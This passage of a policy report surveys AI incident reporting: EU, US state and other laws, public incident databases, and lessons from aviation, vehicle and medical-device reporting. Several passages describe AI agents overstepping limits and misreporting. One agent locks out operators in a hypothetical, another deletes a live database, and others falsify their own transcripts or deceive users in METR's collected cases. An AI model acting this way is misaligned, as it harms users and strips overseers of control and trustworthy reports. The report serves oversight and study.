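Definitions can also fail in ways that a single case does not reveal. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a set of criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten incidents. They drew on existing AI laws and on reporting systems in public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, and assessed the law as it stood in April 2026. The framework has eight criteria:

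1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an existing exemption, such as one for military use, exclude it?
3. Did an AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did a developer lose control? If so, escalate immediately, even if no harm has occurred.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
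6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Each incident is classified as "escalate", "alert" (other countries should receive information or support) or "discard". Of the ten incidents, five were classified as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked well for a severe event with a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI, such as a campaign in which state-backed hackers used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage. One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

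Classification failed when harm built up from many small events. Users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, so a system that assesses incidents one by one would discard them all. The framework caught this case because its fourth criterion groups related events.

The severity scale was also a problem because it has no good measure for distress or loss of dignity. As a result, even as a group, the images did not reach level 4 in any one category of harm. They scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining these scores. The study still counts the case as having passed the severity test. That is a reasonable judgement about the harm, but it was the assessors' own, and others might have decided differently. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge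 that their method involves such judgement calls.

Near misses were also difficult, because the actual harm could be smaller than the potential harm. Researchers found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and accessed it in less than three minutes. It held about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. The actual harm scored 2 or 3, but an attacker could have raised it to 4 or 5. This case became an alert under the near-miss criterion, which has no equivalent in the EU's definition or the state laws.

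In another case that ended as an alert, a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. Under the federal definition, this would be a control incident if the agent acted on its own, but not if its operator told it to attack the volunteer. There is no way to know which happened without the operator's records.

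The study's hardest case was psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure does not show how many of them the chatbot made worse, and usually no one can tell whether the harm would have happened without a given conversation. Gomez and colleagues call such problems "standing conditions". They affect many people at a low level all the time, so a rule that responds to the presence of harm would trigger either permanently or never. They also do not occur on a particular date, so no one can measure how long they took to detect or report.

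## Who must report, to whom and how fast

Once an event meets a law's definition, the company must work out which authority to tell, how soon and in how much detail. The EU and three US states have adopted reporting requirements specifically for AI. In most other places, companies must report AI incidents only when an older rule applies, such as one on data breaches.

### High-risk systems in the EU

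Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report "immediately" once it has found a certain or reasonably likely link between its system and the incident, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. It must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026).

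Few providers will understand an incident within two days, so the Act lets them send an incomplete first report and finish it later. They must investigate, and until they have told the authority, they may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority then has seven days to act, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts.

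A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first and then the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. Under Article 73, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate rules on medical devices already cover injuries and deaths.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for these reports. It has separate date fields for when the incident happened, when it was detected, when the company realised it had to report it, and when it submitted the report. An official can therefore see whether a delay arose in noticing the problem, recognising that it was reportable, or sending the form. Companies can mark a report as initial, follow-up or final.

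The Act told the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reported that the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus postponed Article 73

The reporting duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, did not change that date, because its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter.

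But the first of those sections contains the test for whether a system is high-risk. No system formally counts as high-risk until that section applies, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the use. Article 73 therefore appears to be in force but not yet to cover any systems. This is an inference from the structure of the Act, because the Omnibus does not address the point directly.

Some systems may stay outside the duty for much longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027, sells it to private employers and never redesigns it may never have to report an incident under Article 73. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

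The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The same applies to AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems used in critical infrastructure. If OpenAI and a start-up each sold a recruitment tool based on the same OpenAI model, OpenAI would report a serious incident to the AI Office, while the start-up would report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred.

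For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete, which matters when logs may last only 30 days. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company is late in answering a formal request. For other high-risk systems, the member states set the penalties.

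### The most capable models in the EU

Article 55, which the postponement does not affect, covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes these reports.

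The article requires reporting "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. A court could still find that a six-month wait was undue, so Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) go too far when they argue, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, that nobody can breach a duty with no stated period. But a regulator would have to argue each case, whereas anyone can check whether a company missed a 15-day limit.

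The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fills this gap for the companies that sign it. Its time limits begin when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of event | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
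| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Signatories also agree to update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send a final one within 60 days of resolving it. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, the Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that match the information the code requires. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

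The code also defines near misses, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it leaves the provider to judge whether one matters. The AI Office learns of a near miss mainly if the provider has reason to think it seriously undermines the safety case for its model, and the provider has the most to lose from that conclusion.

Providers that break Article 55 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and it gives the public no general right to see the reports.

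### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, so the office may learn of the most urgent incidents after other authorities do.

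The report itself can be very short. In the statute, as reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, it contains:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model.

The statute does not require a report to include the model's version, the logs or an explanation of the cause. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Reporting therefore takes little work, and a developer can do it before it has finished investigating, so the office may have to find out for itself why the incident happened.

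Members of the public can also send reports. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

Journalists and competitors cannot obtain these reports through a public records request. The office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. Readers may still guess which company each entry concerns, because there are few frontier developers and incidents are well publicised.

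The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% maximum would be $600 million.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). That is a fifth of the 15 days California allows, but the period starts only when the company determines that an incident has occurred. A company that spends three weeks deciding whether its model's deception "materially increased" a catastrophic risk could therefore report after 24 days without missing the deadline. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation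 and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois enacted its law in mid-2026. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the state's emergency management agency will administer it in consultation with the attorney general. The law's main addition is an audit requirement. The Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University sees the three laws as one coherent system, in which California and New York supply the reporting duties and an oversight office, and Illinois supplies the auditors. The shared definitions make it easier for a company to comply with all three laws, but it still has to send separate reports to different agencies, and no agency is responsible for combining them.

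### An invented incident under EU and Californian law

Suppose that in January 2028 a Californian developer launches an agent that ranks emergency calls in Lyon. The AI Act lists such agents as high-risk, and this one runs on the developer's own frontier model. On 1 March a caller dies after an ambulance arrives late, and the staff blame a shortage of crews. On 6 March the developer's engineers learn from the logs that the agent had overruled the staff, then locked them out when they tried to correct its ranking.

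The event is a serious incident in the EU because someone died. It is a critical safety incident in California because the developer lost control of a frontier model and this caused a death. If both periods start on 6 March, the deadlines are:

| Date | EU AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The developer should report immediately | The 15-day period begins |
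| 16 March | Last day for the first report | The developer need not have reported yet |
| 21 March | Has had a report for at least five days | Last day for the report |
| 23 March | Last day to act, if the report arrived on 16 March | Has a short statement, with no update required |

By late March, the AI Office should know which system was involved and what the developer has done about it. It can demand the logs, and the developer must keep investigating. California knows the date, why the event qualifies, and that an agent in France locked out its operators, but the state might need to ask for anything else.

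The AI Office has to forward the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based, which is Ireland if the representative is in Dublin. The French authority might therefore first hear about the agent from the emergency call centre, even though the caller died in France.

If the developer has also sold the agent to a city in California and believes callers there are in immediate danger, it has until 7 March to warn an appropriate authority. New York's 72-hour deadline would be 9 March if the developer concluded on 6 March that the event was a critical safety incident.

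If the same death had happened in December 2026, Article 73 would probably not have applied. The developer would have had to report only under Article 55, within ten days if it had signed the code of practice and "without undue delay" if it had not. The outcome in California would have been the same.

### Federal demands in the United States

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. The Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the related laws that do exist. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, and some federal laws do the same for sectors such as healthcare and finance. The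 Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its product.

A developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear federal duty to tell anyone if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed. The rule for listed companies is also a poor substitute for such a duty because it covers only incidents that matter to investors, and twenty false visa applications would hardly change the value of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

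The visa applications did prompt the government to act. Anthropic told the State Department about them on 8 October 2026, and the next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, announced that companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The task force's statement mentioned no penalty or means of enforcement. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may well comply, but to punish one for not reporting, an official would have to find another law it had broken.

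The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), and began work on a 120-day timetable ending early in 2027. Hoefer adds that it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA released their voluntary guidance the next day.

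In November, the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This would be a form of safe harbour, a legal promise that information reported in good faith will not be used, or not fully, against the reporter. But an appeal to agencies is weaker than a promise in law, and it does not bind state attorneys general or people who sue for damages, so a company's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible.

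In the most recent step, on 3 December, the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four central goals of their September accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. One of the goals is to hire outside auditors. They could find incidents that a company has overlooked or kept quiet, but this would help only if their contracts let them tell the government.

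Congress has several proposals before it. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. This would cover many events that did no harm. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the draft with the state laws.

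That draft would also override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so much state law. The danger is that Congress removes California's incident-reporting duty before an equally strong federal one is working.

California's law already offers a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it breaks California law, so a voluntary federal procedure could become enforceable for any company that opted into it. However,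 California might receive fewer reports, because the federal standard does not have to require reporting to the state.

### China and twenty other jurisdictions

China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, have much shorter deadlines. An ordinary network operator has four hours to report a "relatively major" incident to the provincial internet regulator, and an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour. These rules mainly concern incidents on the operator's own network, so if an AI agent broke into a network, the network's operator would have to report it but the agent's developer might not. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require providers to report illegal content they discover, but do not set a deadline in hours.

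The best overview of the rest of the world is the August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues. They examined AI rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, and also recorded where they had looked for a rule and confirmed there was none. Of their 105 records on reporting serious incidents, 78 were confirmed absences and 27 were provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting.

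Counting records somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a country with a working reporting duty can also have several records of absent duties. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of any kind: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have one only through EU law, so half the jurisdictions have no duty of their own.

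Schwab and colleagues checked whether each of the 27 provisions names a recipient, a triggering event, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen state no consequence. Only three give both a time limit and a consequence: Article 73, the Omnibus provision that redirects some reports to the AI Office, and a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own use of generative AI. None of the sampled provisions in force outside the EU binds AI providers to report serious incidents.

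Many countries instead extend a reporting system they already have. India's computer emergency response team, for example, requires notice of certain cyber incidents within six hours and has added AI-assisted attacks to the list. Extending a system is quick because officials and channels are already in place. But a system designed for data breaches may miss an AI failure that exposes no data, even if it does serious damage.

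South Korea's guidelines for financial companies go further by calling for an immediate report when an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has occurred or may occur. They therefore cover near misses without the company first having to judge whether the event was important enough. But the guidelines are voluntary, set no deadline in hours and apply to only one industry.

Every duty in the survey requires an organisation to report on its own model, product or service. The EU's AI Office has the most complete picture because it receives reports from all providers of the most capable models sold in Europe. Even in the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports from different providers. If the same flaw caused a failure below the reporting threshold at each of five companies, no authority in the twenty jurisdictions would be responsible for noticing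 the pattern.

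## What collections of incident reports can show

An authority that combined reports from many companies might notice a flaw that several of them share. It would find it much harder to tell whether AI systems were becoming more reliable, because the number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents detected and reported.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1 million tasks in a year and cause 400 incidents. People detect and report 10% of them, so a database receives 40 reports. The next year the company halves the incident rate, but customers give the agents 4 million tasks, so the agents cause 800 incidents. Journalists have taken an interest by then, and people report 15% of the incidents, so the database receives 120 reports.

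| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 4 million | × 4 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 400 | 200 | × 0.5 |
| Share reported | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Reports | 40 | 120 | × 3 |

Reports tripled and incidents doubled, even though the agents became twice as reliable per task. Nobody could work out the rise in incidents or the improvement in reliability from the reports alone.

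A regulator who also knew the number of tasks could calculate that reports per million tasks fell from 40 to 30. The incident rate must then have fallen too, unless the share of incidents reported dropped by a quarter or more. The regulator could check whether anything had made people less likely to report incidents, such as the company closing its complaints page.

The share of incidents that are reported is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, because an incident can be missed at many points. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) list six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of the incidents that reached each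 stage passed it, only 12% of all incidents would enter the database.

Collections of incident reports miss some kinds of harm more often than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user may go viral and enter a collection within a day. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may harm far more people, but they may never learn why a bank refused them a loan.

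### How the public databases gather cases

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because, as he recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), companies were repeating each other's mistakes and nobody kept a shared record. Members of the public submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors group them into incidents. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses. By spring 2026 it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the submissions. Its numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November.

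The editors' own research affects how fast the database grows. The database grew by 148 incidents between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo led him to search the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Others describe much older events, including the failure of an earthquake alert system in Turkey in 2023. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

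The OECD's automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses a news service to group articles about the same event and language models to classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. It held 14,530 incidents and hazards in spring 2026 and about 18,935 by mid-November. Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so it may count a follow-up story a week later as a second incident. Its recent hazards also include items that few people would call events, such as Norway's limits on new data centres and a German official's forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. According to the OECD, incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, so some of the growth in the total comes from more coverage of AI in general.

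The AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is now an open resource, independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It covers more than AI, and a controversy need not involve harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,478 of its entries to study how organisations respond to incidents. The same event can appear in more than one database, so adding their totals would count some events twice.

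All three databases depend heavily on press reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that such databases miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any other company in the sample except Alphabet. This is weak evidence that its products are less reliable, because more than a billion people use them and journalists follow the company closely.

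Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much larger, which would mean that under-reporting is growing. Companies' own figures, such as the number of accounts they ban for misuse, have a different bias, because a company that spends more on detection finds more misuse.

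News reports rarely contain enough detail to establish a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. A database listed the cause as "distributional bias", but an engineer could not tell from that label which data or instructions to change. Companies have the details, but McGregor says their lawyers fear that a written account of harm could become evidence in a lawsuit.

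### Attempts to correct the counts

Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw counts:

- Analysts do not define incidents in the same way, so their counts are not comparable.
- A count cannot distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one.
- People tend to read missing data as an absence of harm.
- Totals are very sensitive to reporting bias.

The method starts with a precise question of the form "Among these subjects exposed to this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur per year?" The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Comparing two periods removes any bias that stays the same in both. For example, if a database captured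 10% of incidents each year, the ratio between the years would still be correct.

The result falls into one of four categories. A problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "receding" if both are falling. It is "mitigating" if more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm, and "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each exposure does more harm.

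The researchers tried the method on conversations in which US users turn to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, to find out how often the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them. A search of the OECD monitor found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Most such conversations never reach the news, so they built their main estimate from other sources. OpenAI had published the share of weekly users whose conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%), and how often successive models responded well to difficult conversations of this kind. Combining this with user numbers gave:

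| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Harm rose by about 70% while each conversation became safer, much as in the invented example of the agents. The totals may be far too high, because they apply OpenAI's results on difficult conversations to every relevant conversation and assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The direction of the trend is more certain, since the same exaggeration in both years would cancel out. Even so, after allowing for errors in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a probability of only 59%, "escalating" 10%, and no clear classification 32%. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks mostly go unreported.

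Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrowed a different idea from epidemiology. During an epidemic, health agencies often have to act on incomplete case counts, so they declare which phase the outbreak has reached. The paper defines six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. No recorded cases.
2. Rare cases.
3. Rapid expansion without effective controls.
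4. A persistently high level without effective controls.
5. A persistent but lower level, with controls that work.
6. Rare cases, with controls that work.

Abraham and colleagues used data on driverless cars to check whether a public database can identify the phase. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database never recorded more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers used the same rules to assign a phase to each month, the two sources matched 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance.

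Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, but incidents per million miles declined. The decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it suggests an improvement without establishing one.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts, not an algorithm, should declare the phase, using the database and their knowledge of the industry. To show that this can work, they used the database's entries to identify when Waymo and Cruise had expanded in California. This is a weak test because they already knew the history and had seen the state's data. They also acknowledge that the changes they identified were in how much the cars drove, not how safely.

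The public wants such declarations. According to the paper, the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model" in an informal blog post. Four days later, a Guardian headline said a "study" had found that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

### Collections of agent incidents

Agents have attracted more specialised collections. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR compiled the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The cases came from several places:

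- METR took 18 from its own tests of the companies' models. It had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and picked the most interesting.
- A language model searched public documents and found 24, of which 21 were in Anthropic's published reports on its models and 3 in an OpenAI blog post.
- Companies shared 2 anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. An AI grader then scored each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

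Nearly half the list comes from Anthropic's own documents, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's agents behave worst, because a company that published nothing would have contributed no public cases. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. A few months later, agents in the attack on Hugging Face falsified some of the commands in their own transcripts. After that attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

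METR's list is enough to refute a claim that agents never knowingly exceed their instructions. It cannot show how often they do, because METR picked striking cases and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

A larger collection shows how much the choice of sources matters. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 types of source, found 602 candidate records, and had 487 after merging duplicates. They separate events that harmed a real party from demonstrations that harm was possible. An agent built on generative AI took the action itself in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm.

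Readers can learn almost nothing from that figure about how dangerous an agent is to use. Across the whole registry, 179 of the 202 attacks and failures observed in use did real harm, compared with 5 of the 285 records in which researchers disclosed a flaw or demonstrated an attack. The overall percentage therefore falls whenever researchers publish more demonstrations. A single security website supplied 75 of the 336 records. None of those 75 involved real harm, and leaving them out raises the share of records that did from 24% to 31%.

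The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, covers only failures that an attacker triggers. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker, such as the Replit coding assistant's deletion of a live database. Passing every InjecAgent test is no evidence that an agent avoids failures of that kind.

### The design of older reporting systems

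Other industries have collected incident reports for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine of them in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes a reporting system by seven design choices. The table applies these choices to aviation's confidential system for reporting near misses and to the federal order on reporting crashes of automated vehicles.

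| Design choice | Aviation near misses | Automated vehicle crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Pilots and other aviation staff report to NASA | Manufacturers and operators report to the road safety regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk developed | Hazards and near misses | Crashes |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory |
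| Anonymity | NASA removes names | The company is identified |
| What follows | Safety warnings and shared data | Investigations and recalls |

Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer information. An industry that wants both usually needs more than one system.

### Confidential reports in aviation

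In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1975 to spread safety warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, asked NASA to run it because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the reporter's identity from each report, and the FAA cannot use a report in enforcement, with some exceptions. Unions and airlines helped design the wider set of voluntary programmes that followed.

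The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than 2 million reports. Near misses are valuable partly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so a system that recorded only major harm would have missed more than 99% of the incidents.

Wei and Heim credit the ASRS with revealing hazards that no other source had identified. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* claims that, across aviation as a whole, decades of improvements prompted by incidents have cut fatalities eightyfold since 1970. Compulsory accident investigations, better engines and better navigation were also introduced during those decades, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from confidential reports.

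The system has the same statistical weakness as the AI databases. NASA states that its reports cannot show how often a type of event occurs or whether it is becoming more common, because people choose whether to report. Coverage can still be high for a well-defined event. A study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that 91% were recorded in the aviation regulator's databases, which combined reports from the main source with those from at least ten others.

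Railways tried to copy the ASRS and mostly failed. NASA also runs the rail version, which offers similar confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since June 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The requirement applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA can fine companies that do not comply.

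NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving driver assistance, and its first release of data, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months. Teslas accounted for 273 of them. But companies could report only the crashes they knew about, and Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The order also does not require companies to report mileage, so NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers.

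The reports have led to repairs. In 2024, NHTSA began investigating a series of incidents, some of them reported under the order, in which Waymo's cars had hit gates, chains and similar obstacles. Waymo changed its software and recalled about 1,200 cars. A handful of similar crashes was enough to identify the fault, though not to establish an overall crash rate.

Companies can leave a crucial fact out of a report even when reporting is compulsory. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

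Carmakers resisted disclosure long before they sold automated cars. When NHTSA's rules were unclear about which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers gave confusing answers or denied that a defect existed. Wei and Heim cite one company that later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied.

### Device reports to the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device makers to report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The agency receives more than 2 million device reports a year. According to an analysis cited by Wei and Heim, about 90% of the reports in the agency's central database are mandatory reports from manufacturers.

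Surgical staplers show both the value of incident reports and how they can be kept out of public view. The FDA found more than 41,000 reports about staplers for internal use from 2011 to March 2018, including 366 reports of deaths. In 2021 it placed the devices in a stricter category, with new requirements for testing and labelling. For years, however, manufacturers had sent many malfunction reports through a separate summary programme, so surgeons searching the public database could not see them. The FDA ended that programme in 2019.

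The number of reports can also change abruptly without any change in the device. Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips filed only 30 reports that it linked to crumbling foam in its breathing machines. It recalled millions of machines in June 2021, and by the end of 2023 the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports about the foam. Reports increased because users had learned what to look for. An analyst who read the reports as a failure rate would have dated the start of the problem ten years too late.

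### Compulsory and voluntary systems compared

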